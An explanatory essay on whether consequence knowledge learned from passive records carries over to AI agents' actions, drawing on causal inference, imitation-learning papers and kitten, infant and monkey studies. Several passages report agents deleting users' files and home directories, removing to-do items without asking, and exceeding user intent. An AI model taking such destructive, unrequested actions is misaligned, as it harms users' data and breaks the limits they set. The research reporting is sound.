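# Does knowledge of action consequences learned from passive data carry over to acting?

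## What does it mean to know what an action will do, and to use that knowledge?

Large AI models learn mostly from records. A language model, which produces text one fragment at a time, learns from web pages, books and program code, and a video model learns from recordings of moving things. These records contain many actions and their consequences, such as a forum post by somebody who deleted the wrong folder or a film of a glass sliding off a table. A model trained on enough of them can often tell a user what an action would do. Developers now also let such models act by connecting them to tools, such as a command line or a robot arm, and having them work through a task over many steps. Such a system is called an agent. It is not obvious that what a model has learned about other people's actions will still be useful when it has to choose actions itself and deal with the results.

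Passive data is a fixed record that the learner cannot influence. "Passive" describes the learner, not the people in the record, who may have been very active. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for recordings such as video that have no action labels. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) also applies it to expert demonstrations with every action written down, and that wider sense fits the problem better. In an interactive setting, the model's own actions change what it observes next. For example, a model learns passively when it reads a thousand accounts of disk clean-ups, and interactively when it types a delete command and then lists the folder to see what is left.

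*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user with a nearly full disk who asks an agent to free up some space. The risky action is deleting files without checking whether they matter. Suppose the disk holds a large browser cache, which nobody would miss, and a folder named "old" with the only copy of the user's photographs.

### Policies, and how a model comes to have one

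At each step, the agent has to pick an action given its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. The rule it uses to pick is its policy, which Zhu writes as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h and the task g. A policy for the disk might give a probability of 0.7 to listing the largest folders, 0.2 to emptying the cache and 0.1 to deleting "old".

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to get a policy from passive data. For instance, a developer takes the command logs of a thousand administrators who freed up disk space and adjusts the policy until it gives a high probability to whatever each of them typed next. Training maximises the sum of log π(a | h, g) over all the recorded steps. That sum does not include how much space the administrators gained or whether anyone lost a file. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with a language model already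 trained on a large amount of text. The developer collects example outputs, such as good replies to "my disk is full", and trains the model to reproduce them.

Reinforcement learning starts from results instead. The agent tries the task, a program or a person scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that lead to high scores more likely. For the disk, the score could be a point for every gigabyte freed and a heavy penalty for every lost photograph. Without the penalty, the agent would probably learn to delete photographs, because they are large. This kind of training usually relies on on-policy data, which the current policy produces by acting in its environment. Here, that means logs of the agent's own attempts at the clean-up, including the mistakes it currently tends to make. The administrators' logs are not on-policy data, however good they are, and strictly, neither are the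 agent's own logs from last month if training has changed the policy since.

### Predicting a consequence

Knowing what an action will do can be given an exact meaning. It is a prediction of the next observation from the history and the action, p(o′ | h, a), where o′ stands for what the agent will see next. A model that predicts what follows from a situation is a world model, and people use that term whether or not the model takes a candidate action as an input. The difference is important for anyone who wants to act on the predictions. As Zhu explains, a predictor that gets no action as input averages over whatever the people in the record tended to do:

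p(o′ | h) = Σₐ π_record(a | h) · p(o′ | h, a)

Suppose that 95 out of 100 recorded users with full disks emptied the cache and lost nothing, while the other 5 deleted a personal folder and regretted it. The predictor then puts the chance of a loss at 5 percent. This is a good forecast of what happens to people with full disks, but it is useless to an agent that is about to delete the personal folder, because the chance of a loss from that action is 100 percent.

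Supplying the action fixes much of this, but seeing an action in a record is still different from choosing it. Causality researchers call setting a variable by one's own choice an intervention, and write it do(a). Lampinen and colleagues describe their agents' moves as do(X = x), the act of forcing a variable X to the value x. An agent therefore needs p(o′ | h, do(a)), the prediction for an action that it chooses itself. This prediction matches the recorded frequencies if the people in the record based their actions only on the recorded history. It can differ if a confounder, an unrecorded factor, influenced both the action and its outcome, as when administrators deleted folders only after the owner had told them on the phone that the files were junk.

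### Four abilities that look like one

A model can correctly predict that a command will delete the photographs and still run it. People say that a model "knows" a deletion is dangerous when it does any of several different things. It may say that the command would permanently remove the folder and its contents. It may call the deletion dangerous when asked, which takes some view of what the photographs are worth to their owner. It may spot the danger in a log of forty commands without being told which one matters. Or it may avoid the deletion while freeing up space, without anyone mentioning the danger.

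Tang and colleagues built their evaluation around most of these distinctions. They collected logs in which agents had done something risky and made three tests from each log. In the first, the model reads a short abstract description of the situation and the action, and says whether the action is risky. In the second, it judges the log itself. In the third, it receives the log cut off before the risky step and has to continue the task. Success rates fell from each test to the next. None of the three tests checks prediction separately, because the description and the full log already include what the agent did and sometimes what happened as a result.

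Their examples of single failures show that a model can have one of these abilities and lack another. One description had a robot take a burning pot off the heat, which spilled some of the hot contents on the counter. A Llama 3 model answered that this was not risky, although the question stated the consequence. (The example is arguable, since leaving the pot to burn was also unsafe.) GPT-4o-mini passed nearly all of the tests with abstract descriptions, but it judged a log to be free of risk in which the agent saw that cars on one road had a green light and then told pedestrians to cross that road. Claude 3 Opus recognised the risk in about three quarters of the full logs, but it made a risky choice when it had to act. Told to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title, it found preparation for a maths exam and for a project presentation, both in progress, and deleted both items without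 asking the user.

A recent accident outside the laboratory closely resembles the disk example. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, a developer wanted a script to clear out temporary files, and Claude Opus 4.8 ran a safety test on it. The test correctly marked deletion of the home directory, where a user's own files live, as dangerous. The clean-up step after the test then deleted that directory because it used the same variable name as the test. Nothing in the story suggests that the model foresaw what its own clean-up line would remove, so it may well have failed to predict the deletion rather than known the danger and gone ahead anyway.

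This is clearer in other accidents. TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, which relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, describes a Claude agent that was emptying a test copy of some files. The copy contained 614 folders that were pointers to the developer's working files, and the agent followed them and deleted about 48,000 of those files. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 in Codex, its coding agent. According to Thibault Sottiaux, whose explanation Willison (2026) reproduces, in most of the reported deletions the model tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that holds the home directory's location, and mistakenly deleted the home directory instead. These are anecdotes, and two of them rest on users' own accounts, but they show that we can't tell from the lost files alone which ability was lacking.

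A correct action also doesn't prove that an agent knows the action's consequences. An agent trained to imitate administrators who always move files to the recycle bin would save the photographs without knowing what permanent deletion does. Researchers therefore measure statements and actions separately. The knowing-doing gap is the difference between how often a model states the right action or danger and how often it acts accordingly.

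### What would count as transfer

If an agent leaves the photographs alone after training on ten thousand examples of agents doing so in the same circumstances, it has shown only that it can repeat what they did. To show transfer, it has to succeed with actions, situations or dangers that are absent from the training data. An experimenter therefore has to know, and preferably control, the coverage of the data, meaning how far they contain the situations and actions that the agent will meet or consider. A fair version of the disk test might train the agent on records that contain only ordinary folders, then test it on a disk that includes a pointer to live files.

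The method of evaluation also matters. An open-loop evaluation compares a model's predictions with a fixed record, such as what a terminal printed after each command. A closed-loop evaluation carries out the model's own actions and scores what happens. The two can give very different results. Zhu notes that a world model can predict observations accurately and still miss the aspects of a situation that matter most for choosing an action. A model that correctly predicts the results of 999 deletions out of 1,000 scores well in open-loop evaluation, but if the policy keeps choosing the one it predicts wrongly, the user loses the photographs every time. Evidence of transfer therefore has to come from closed-loop evaluation. That evaluation should also measure whether the agent completes the task, since an agent could avoid losing files by deleting nothing, which would not free any disk space.

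Few experiments meet both conditions. Lampinen and colleagues ran one that does, in a small artificial world of five linked variables. Their agent learned by behaviour cloning from expert records in which one particular variable never affected another. At test time that link was present, and the agent could reach its goal only by finding and using it through its own interventions. The tests by Tang and colleagues are much closer to real computer work, and in the last one the agent does act, with a second language model simulating the tools. But nobody knows which of the dangers in these tests had already appeared in the models' training. The tests measure whether a model uses what it knows, not whether that knowledge transfers to something new.

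### Why the behaviour of deployed models is hard to read

Language models are trained in stages, only some of which are passive. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, which can teach it a surprising amount about actions. If the text is a recorded terminal session, in which commands alternate with their printed results, then learning to predict the next command is behaviour cloning, and learning to predict the result is learning a world model. Zhu makes this point in general terms, and adds that such training does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar interventions. The model that pretraining produces is called a base model. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which is still passive, followed by reinforcement learning, which is not.

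The agents in use in 2025 and 2026 had been trained in all of these ways. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for GPT-5-Codex on real coding tasks in a variety of environments, where the model learned to run tests repeatedly until they passed. OpenAI lists public internet data among the training sources for GPT-5.6 and says that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning.

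Sometimes later training targets the danger directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that an innocent instruction like "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. The company had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits made by the user. During reinforcement learning, it therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits, and it rewarded the model for not reverting them. It also added instructions to the prompt of its command-line tool. If GPT-5.3-Codex now frees up disk space and leaves the photographs alone, the cause could be the thousands of stories about lost files on the internet, but it could just as well be the reward or the extra instructions. We can't tell which from the good behaviour alone.

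Bad behaviour is equally ambiguous. OpenAI found that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 does, though still rarely. It may have learned too little from the records about the harm this can do, or it may have learned to press on because it was rewarded for finished work. We cannot separate these explanations by comparing two finished products. The difference hardly matters to somebody deciding whether to give an agent access to their files, because they will be using the finished product, but it matters a great deal for working out what can be learned from passive data.

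Researchers can avoid this problem by studying models trained only on passive data. They can train a small agent from scratch on records they generated themselves, so that they know exactly what it has seen, or they can take a base model and give it a few examples in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues did both. Their base model was Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. At the time, they considered it unclear whether reinforcement learning was needed to bring out a language model's causal abilities. Both kinds of study have limits. A world of five variables is much simpler than a disk with somebody's photographs on it, and it is very hard to be sure that a supposedly new danger does not appear in a base model's pretraining text.

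## What do animals and people learn about danger by watching and by acting?

Researchers can strictly control what an animal has seen by raising it in the dark. Richard Held and Alan Hein did this with kittens in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). They asked whether a young animal can learn to guide its movements by sight just from seeing the world go past, or whether it must see how the view changes when it moves itself. According to *Rediscovering Richard Held*, a reappraisal of Held's research, the experiment has become iconic among scientists who link perception to action.

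### Walking kittens and their passengers

Held and Hein kept ten pairs of kittens in darkness except for three hours a day, which each pair spent in a round, striped enclosure. The two kittens were joined by an arm that turned on a central post. One wore a harness and could walk, while the other sat in a small gondola that kept its legs off the floor. When the first kitten walked or turned, the linkage moved the gondola in the same way, so both kittens saw much the same scenery.

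The main test was the visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath one half and far below the other. Each kitten started on a board in the middle and could step off on either side. The kittens that had walked always stepped off on the shallow side, while those carried in the gondola chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. The carried kittens also failed to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface. After Held and Hein let them run about in a lit room for 48 hours, they passed the same tests. This quick recovery makes it unlikely that the gondola had damaged their sight or legs.

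Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to produce the changes in its view by moving, not just see them. But a kitten in a gondola also has little reason to pay attention. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, describe a later replication that tested this with two new groups of kittens. One group could not walk but could control the motion of their own carts. The other sat in a cart that never moved, in front of a display of moving toy cars. Both groups responded appropriately at the visual cliff, and the experimenters concluded that attention to a changing scene matters and self-produced walking does not. The toy-car result is stronger evidence against Held and Hein, because a kitten that steers its cart is still acting in a sense. Froese and Ortiz-Garin reply that all of these kittens could move their heads and eyes, so even the ones watching toy cars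 could learn how their own movements changed what they saw.

Another reported objection is that the kittens carried passively in Held and Hein's original experiment may have seen the drop but not yet connected what they saw to the movements of their legs. Held and Hein could not rule this out because they could observe only how the kittens moved, not what they saw.

The effect of being in control is hard to isolate. In a recent experiment with pairs of mice in virtual reality, one mouse's walking determined what both mice saw, and the visual brain area developed poorly in the mouse without control. Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that this mouse could still move, but its movements bore no regular relation to what it saw. That could explain the result just as well as the lack of control could.

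Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to fix this in an experiment with human adults. They seated 35 pairs of blindfolded people at opposite sides of a box, each holding a device that vibrated according to its distance from an object. Both devices sat on the same sliding bar. One person moved the bar while the other let a hand travel with it, and both then judged which of two objects, 5 and 8 centimetres wide, was wider. Froese and Ortiz-Garin found no evidence that controlling the bar made a difference. It was a pilot study, and several participants said afterwards that they had used tricks that did not involve sensing space. Adults have also had decades of practice with their hands, so the result is only weak evidence of how a kitten or a baby first learns.

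### Babies at the edge

Babies start to crawl at different ages, so researchers can compare babies of similar age who have different amounts of crawling experience. Adolph (2000), in *Specificity of Learning*, cites a 1984 study in which Bertenthal, Campos and Barrett put babies aged 7.5 to 8.5 months on the visual cliff. Of those who had been crawling for about 11 days, 35 percent avoided the deep side, compared with 65 percent of those who had been crawling for about 41 days. Babies can perceive depth months before they crawl, so the newer crawlers had probably seen the drop. The early crawlers might have been more cautious already, but Adolph notes that across several studies crawling experience predicted avoidance regardless of the age at which a baby started crawling.

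Mothers see much the same thing at home. *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, a review of this research, describes a period after babies begin to crawl when they would go straight over the edge of a bed or staircase if nobody stopped them. Some evidence also suggests that moving under one's own control matters even without the effort of crawling. Babies who move around in a wheeled walker or a powered device respond like crawlers to a room whose side walls move, according to *Do Balance Demands Induce Shifts in Visual Proprioception in Crawling Infants?*. However, that test measures how babies use vision to sense their own motion and involves no drop.

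Joseph Campos and his colleagues proposed that crawling teaches babies to fear heights, perhaps through near-falls and through parents who grab them at the edge of the changing table. If so, the fear should protect a baby in any posture. Adolph tested this with 19 nine-month-olds who had been sitting for an average of 104 days and crawling for 45. She put each baby at the edge of a gap 76 centimetres deep, with no safety glass, and placed a toy on the other side. An experimenter caught the babies who fell. Adolph varied the width of the gap between trials to find the widest one each baby could usually manage in each posture. It averaged 26.6 centimetres for sitting and leaning across, and 10.1 for crawling.

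The babies judged this limit very well when sitting, falling on only 19 percent of the trials with risky gaps, but they fell on 61 percent when crawling. Six of the 19 babies tried every gap while crawling, including one of 90 centimetres, although they judged their limits accurately when sitting. The other 13 showed some caution when crawling, but far too little. Adolph repeated the experiment with 17 more babies and an improved apparatus, and eight of them fell into the 90-centimetre gap when crawling but not when sitting.

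Falling didn't help either. After a baby fell, Adolph presented the same gap again straight away, and the baby went for it on 88 percent of these trials. The babies were less reckless when sitting, which suggests that they hadn't simply learned to rely on being caught. The falls were mild, since most babies only fussed a little, and a single session doesn't rule out that they would learn from a worse fall.

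Babies who have learned which slopes they can safely crawl down have to learn again when they start to walk. Adolph followed babies over many weeks and found that new walkers walked down slopes they had recently refused to crawl down, and took as long to learn as they had the first time. A later study used an adjustable drop-off of up to 90 centimetres. According to an SRCD summary, experienced crawlers refused drops that were too large for them, while new walkers tried to walk off even the highest one. Experienced walkers didn't walk off it but got down in other ways, such as backing or scooting. Adolph takes this as evidence that they weren't afraid of the height.

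Her explanation is that babies learn to sense how far they can lean before they topple, and that they have to learn this separately for each posture. A sitting baby pivots at the hips, a crawling one at the wrists and a walking one at the ankles, and each posture uses different muscles and gives a different view of the ground. Within one posture, the learning carries over well. The babies in the slope study had never met a slope outside the laboratory, and a control group that didn't practice repeatedly on slopes behaved much like the babies who did. They seem to have learned what they needed from weeks of uneventful crawling on ordinary floors. So babies can avoid a danger they haven't experienced, but they need plenty of practice at the kind of action that would get them into trouble.

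### Fear learned from others

Monkeys can learn to fear snakes by watching other monkeys, without going near a snake themselves. In an experiment with ten wild-raised and ten laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys, most of the wild-raised ones were afraid of snakes, while most of the others reacted only mildly (*Fear of Snakes in Wild- and Laboratory-Reared Rhesus Monkeys*, abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*). Susan Mineka and Michael Cook then had laboratory monkeys watch wild-raised ones react to snakes. Most of the observers soon became intensely afraid too, and the fear was still there three months later. In another study, they found that one session of watching was enough to cause significant fear. Observers who could see the frightened monkey but not the snake were upset at first, but this wore off in later sessions.

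Monkeys can also learn fear from video. For *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) filmed two monkeys panicking at a live snake and a very large toy one, then edited the tapes to replace the snake with either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. One of the filmed monkeys had grown up in a laboratory and had itself learned its fear by watching. Twenty-two laboratory monkeys watched the tapes in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Afterwards, each had to reach over an actual toy snake or artificial flowers to get food. Those that had seen the snake tapes hesitated much longer than before and showed more distress, while those that had seen the same panic directed at flowers reached for their food as quickly as before. In a second experiment, with 20 monkeys, the observers likewise learned to fear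 a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

In an earlier experiment, the monkeys had learned about the flowers normally when the flowers signalled food, so they had not simply ignored them. Cook and Mineka think evolution has probably prepared monkeys to fear reptiles, though they admit there is little direct evidence that crocodiles preyed on rhesus monkeys. If they are right, the monkeys' fear came partly from the tape and partly from a predisposition they had before watching it.

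Watching the tapes gave the monkeys a strong aversion to a particular kind of object, which changed what they did. They did not have to learn a new action to benefit from this aversion. Cook and Mineka had already trained them to reach quickly over harmless wooden blocks for food, so a frightened monkey only had to hold back. The experiments did not test whether the monkeys expected a bite, or whether they would have known how to escape a moving snake.

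Watching can also make an animal less careful. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes another of Mineka and Cook's experiments, in which some monkeys first watched a calm companion with a snake. When these monkeys later saw another monkey react with terror, they learned less fear than usual, or none.

People also learn about threats by watching, although the evidence often consists of bodily reactions. In *Observational learning of fear in real time procedure*, participants watched someone close to them take part in an experiment where one of two coloured squares signalled an electric shock. When the observers later saw the squares, their skin responded more strongly to the dangerous one, but only if they had understood which square went with the shock. Their startle reactions increased for both squares, so they had also learned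 some general unease.

Threats learned by observation can affect decisions as well as skin responses. In *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans*, Mueller, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had 89 people learn a threat by observation. A day later, the participants had to find their way from a start to an end point in a computer task. The threat they had only seen influenced their choices, even though avoiding it had a drawback.

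Babies also respond to other people's reactions when they face a drop. In an experiment on a visual cliff that looked 30 centimetres deep, 74 percent of 12-month-olds crossed when their mothers looked happy, and none crossed when their mothers looked afraid. *Decisions at the Brink* warns that several problems make this result hard to interpret. The experimenters had also picked a height at which babies tended to stop and look at their mothers. A baby who feels sure of the ground might not look at her at all.

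### Working out what causes what

In *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (2004), David Lagnado and Steven Sloman compared watching and acting on a task that, unlike avoiding a snake, required understanding how something works. Participants in their four experiments had to work out how the parts of a system formed a chain of causes, though a cause did not always produce its effect. Some people only observed the system, while others intervened by setting a part themselves and seeing what followed. Those who intervened picked the correct causal structure more often. The second and third experiments ruled out better information as the explanation. The fourth supported a simpler explanation, that people who act can use timing as a clue, because whatever changes just after they do something was probably caused by it. If so, part of the advantage of acting comes from a clue that observers could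 also use if they could see the order of events.

These findings are consistent with each other if some dangers lie in an object and others depend on the learner's own body. A venomous snake is dangerous to any monkey, so one monkey can learn from another's terror. Every baby in Adolph's first experiment could manage a 20-centimetre gap when sitting, but none could when crawling. Watching another baby fall would not have shown them how wide a gap they could manage themselves. This explanation is an inference from experiments on different species, ages and tasks, and none of the researchers taught the same learners about each kind of danger both by watching and by acting.

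## Why can records of other agents mislead a model about its own actions?

A model that learns from a record often can't see what the people in it were reacting to, because nobody wrote it down, whereas a monkey that learns from a companion frightened by a snake can usually see the snake too. If the missing factor is a confounder, meaning that it influenced both the action and the outcome, the record can mislead the model about what the action does, even if every entry is accurate.

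### A trader who knows more than the record

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, use the example of an expert stock trader who can tell whether a price is about to rise or fall, perhaps from private information. She buys before every rise and sells before every fall, so she always makes a profit. Suppose that rises and falls are equally common, and that a model learns from a record of her trades that leaves out what she knew. In every entry of that record, she either bought or sold, and made a profit.

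As a forecast of the trader, what the model learns is perfect. It gives her a 50 percent chance of buying and, once she has bought, a 100 percent chance of a profit. Write θ for the hidden direction of the price. The second forecast comes from

P(profit | buy) = Σ_θ P(profit | θ, buy) · P(θ | buy) = 1 · 1 + 0 · 0 = 1

where P(θ | buy) puts all the weight on a rise, because she buys only before rises. Now let the model trade by copying her frequencies. It buys at random, so its purchases have no connection with the direction of the price, and the two directions keep their original odds:

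P(profit | do(buy)) = Σ_θ P(profit | θ, buy) · P(θ) = 1 · ½ + 0 · ½ = ½

The two lines differ only in that P(θ) replaces P(θ | buy). But the model can't work out the second line from the record alone, because it would need to know what happens to somebody who buys before a fall, and the trader never did that. The same record could have come from a market in which every trade makes money, where the right answer would be 1.

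### When a model takes its own guess as evidence

If the model still predicts a certain profit after its own random purchase, it is treating the purchase as a sign that the price will rise. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a delusion, meaning that the model takes an action it generated itself as evidence about something it never observed. They illustrate it with an imagined conversation in which a customer asks a fast-food AI what is on the menu. The AI answers cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that it is tacos, and answers cheeseburgers again the next time. A person who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has probably looked at the menu, but a model can generate the same sentence without anyone having looked. Douglas and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model guesses that a research paper was written by someone called Maxwell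 and then carries on as if this were established. Neither example is an experiment, and language models invent facts for other reasons too.

Such an error can reinforce itself over several steps. Ortega and colleagues show this with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The recorded expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The model imitates the expert for 20 rounds without being told which machine that is.

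Suppose the model starts by playing machine 3, which had a 1/5 probability of being the best, like every other machine, and wins nothing. If the model updates as though the expert had made the choice, machine 3 gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and each of the other four gets 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that machine 3 is the best rises to 1/3, even though it just failed to pay out. If the model counts only the result, machine 3 gets a weight of 0.25 and each of the others gets 0.75, so the probability falls to 1/13.

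Ortega and colleagues ran the imitation three times with the faulty update. One run settled on the best machine, another played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, and the third kept returning to a different wrong machine. With the correct update, all three runs tried several machines and ended up mostly on the best one. These six short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains their results.

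### The remedy, and when a model can do without it

The correct update is the remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose in general. The model should treat what it observes as evidence in the usual way, but treat its own past actions as interventions. It then draws its next action from

P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁), …, do(aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ)

After each step, the model updates the probability of the hidden factor θ by P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a). The faulty update also multiplies by P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen that action given θ. Without this term, the model learns about θ only from the results of its actions, and its policy then converges to the expert's under broad conditions.

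This requires knowing what causes what. For instance, a buyer big enough to push up the price would be right to treat their own purchase as evidence of a rise. A network that has learned only which entries tend to follow which lacks that information, so Ortega and colleagues suggest training it differently. The agent acts for itself, and at each step an expert who can see the hidden factor names the action they would have taken in that position. Training makes the agent more likely to choose the expert's action, while the agent's own action determines what happens next.

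A fixed record can't replace this expert. Once the agent acts differently from the recorded expert, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that begins with the agent's action doesn't help, because the expert in that recording may have chosen the action for a hidden reason that doesn't hold here. Ortega and colleagues stress that this problem would remain even if the record contained every possible sequence of actions and results. In 2021 they considered learning such a policy from demonstrations alone an open problem, and thought that any solution would have to include assumptions about the hidden factor.

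Plain prediction is enough when nothing relevant is hidden. Ortega and colleagues give the example of a task where the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next and the expert follows a fixed policy. Plain prediction is also nearly enough when the agent's observations soon reveal the hidden factor. For example, an agent that lists a folder's contents before deleting the folder may learn most of what the recorded administrator knew about those files. Many practical tasks are probably like this, which would help explain why agents built on next-word prediction work as well as they do.

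### A model that expects itself to play badly

Douglas and colleagues also describe a failure that doesn't depend on hidden information about the world. They illustrate it with a game in which the player puts down three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time whatever follows. A player who starts with a diamond and later plays a heart always loses.

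Suppose a model learns from players who pick every card at random. One in eight of them plays three diamonds and wins. Half start with a heart and half of those win, which makes a quarter of all players. Among the winners, therefore,

P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

A common way to turn such a model into an agent is to tell it that the game ends in a win, ask for the next move and then play that move. This agent starts with a heart two times out of three, which is a mistake. The random players win only a quarter of the games that they start with a diamond, but the agent would win all of them, because it would always follow with two more diamonds, as every winner in the record who started that way did. In effect, it picks its first card as if a random player were going to pick the other two. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

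The agent can correct this by learning from its own games. Its developers have it play many games and train the next model on the ones it won. The agent started a third of its games with a diamond and won them all. It started two thirds with a heart and won half of those, which is also a third of all games. The wins are evenly split, so the next model starts with a diamond half the time. Another round raises that share to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the one after that raises it to (2/3) / (2/3 + 1/6) = 4/5. The odds of a diamond double each round because, in the agent's own games, starting with a diamond wins twice as often as starting with a heart.

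| Policy | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model trained on their games | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The agent didn't strictly need these extra games, because the original record contained enough information about consequences. Everybody in it who played three diamonds won, and there was no confounder, so a program that used the record to predict the result of each complete hand and then picked the best one would have played perfectly from the start. The agent went wrong because it based its play on what winners usually do instead of on what would happen if it played a particular hand to the end.

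### Retraining on the agent's own results

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining on successes leads to the best possible policy under idealised conditions. For a single choice, the probability of an action after k rounds is proportional to its original probability times its chance of success to the power of k:

πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) · P(win | a)ᵏ

If one action succeeds 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent, the ratio of the second action's share to the first's falls by a third in every round. After ten rounds, the ratio is less than 2 percent of its starting value. For games with several moves, the proof starts with the later moves. Once these are good, the chance of winning after each possible first move settles at its true value, and the same argument applies to the first move.

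The theorem covers finite games in which the player sees the full state and the only result is success or failure at the end. It also assumes that each model learns its training games perfectly and that the original policy has some chance of trying each action in every state. The last condition is necessary because, under the formula, an action that starts with zero probability can never gain any.

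Retraining removes delusions for a simpler reason. When the model trades stocks for itself, its purchases don't depend on the hidden direction of the price, so half of them lose money. A model trained on these results correctly learns that buying leads to a profit half the time, without having to see the hidden factor. But the results must be real. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a language model on a web corpus that includes its own text will only confirm its delusions. Even with real results, the model doesn't acquire the trader's private information, so it will still profit on only half of its trades, but it will no longer expect to do better.

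In an early study, presented as a workshop poster in 2024, Douglas and colleagues tested both effects with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In one experiment, the model had to open a padlock by flipping its 15 switches one at a time. The correct setting of the first ten switches was the same in every game, but the other five changed. The recorded experts always knew the full code, and the model did not. In the recordings, the lock was open once the expert had flipped the last switches, so the model predicted success after its own flips too. In a smaller version with three unknown switches, the model was almost 100 percent certain that the lock had opened after trying only four of the eight possible combinations.

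They measured the delusion by comparing the model's predicted chance that the lock had opened with the true chance. After fine-tuning on the model's own attempts, this measure fell from 1.386 to 0.177, where zero is a perfect match. But the model opened the lock in 17.1 percent of games, hardly more than the 16.3 percent before fine-tuning. A model trained from scratch on random flips opened it in only 0.05 percent. So the model had learned most of its skill from the expert record, and acting had mainly corrected its expectations.

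The other experiment used tic-tac-toe and a Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the next action from the history and a desired result. Douglas and colleagues trained it on all 255,168 possible games, prompted it for winning moves against an opponent that played at random, and then fine-tuned it twice on 10,000 of its own games. With a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when moving first. It also rose from 0.62 to 0.68 when moving second, although the model had moved first in all the fine-tuning games. Their measure of incoherence did not fall steadily, and after the second round it was slightly higher than at the start when the model moved first. The theorem guarantees coherence only in the limit, so this doesn't contradict it, but it leaves some doubt about why the model improved. The network had only 2.7 million parameters, and Douglas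 and colleagues left tests on full-scale language models to future work.

### How more input can make a driver worse

Behaviour cloning can also fail because the record includes too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of two cars that learn from the same human driver. The first car receives camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard covered. At most moments in the record, the light is an excellent guide to whether the driver is braking, so the first car learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The second car has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian, and drives well. The paper uses the terms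 causal misidentification and causal confusion for mistakes like the first car's, in which a model treats an effect of an action as its cause.

They tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the model's input. In Pong, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Cloned policies with this addition either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it or never managed it. In Pong, the model with the extra number was better at predicting the expert's moves in games it hadn't trained on, but scored fewer points when it played.

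In a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a model given the car's recent positions predicted the driver's actions better than one without them. But when it controlled the car, it drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. Open-loop evaluation, which only tests predictions of recorded actions, would therefore have favored the worse driver. Nobody had added a misleading signal on purpose, so this experiment is closer to real use than one with a planted signal.

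De Haan and colleagues solved the problem by having the model act. They trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets in the environment and kept the one that earned the most reward. This took only tens of attempts on the two control tasks. In a variation, they asked the expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions differed most between subsets.

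### Which of these failures more data would cure

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, attribute the brake-light problem to feedback rather than confounding. In the tests by de Haan and colleagues, the model's input included everything that influenced the expert. Ordinary behaviour cloning would therefore get it right, given unlimited data that included every situation and a network flexible enough to represent the expert's policy. But when a car brakes by mistake, the model's next input shows that the car has just braked. In the record, braking is nearly always followed by more braking, so the car keeps braking and gets into situations that the human driver never did.

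This seems right in theory, and it means that more data can fix causal confusion. But the data have to include situations in which the misleading signal occurs without the real cause, or the cause without the signal, and careful drivers rarely produce them. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl, so it may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. A few demonstrations with the bowl somewhere else might correct this, but another thousand with the bowl in the same place would not.

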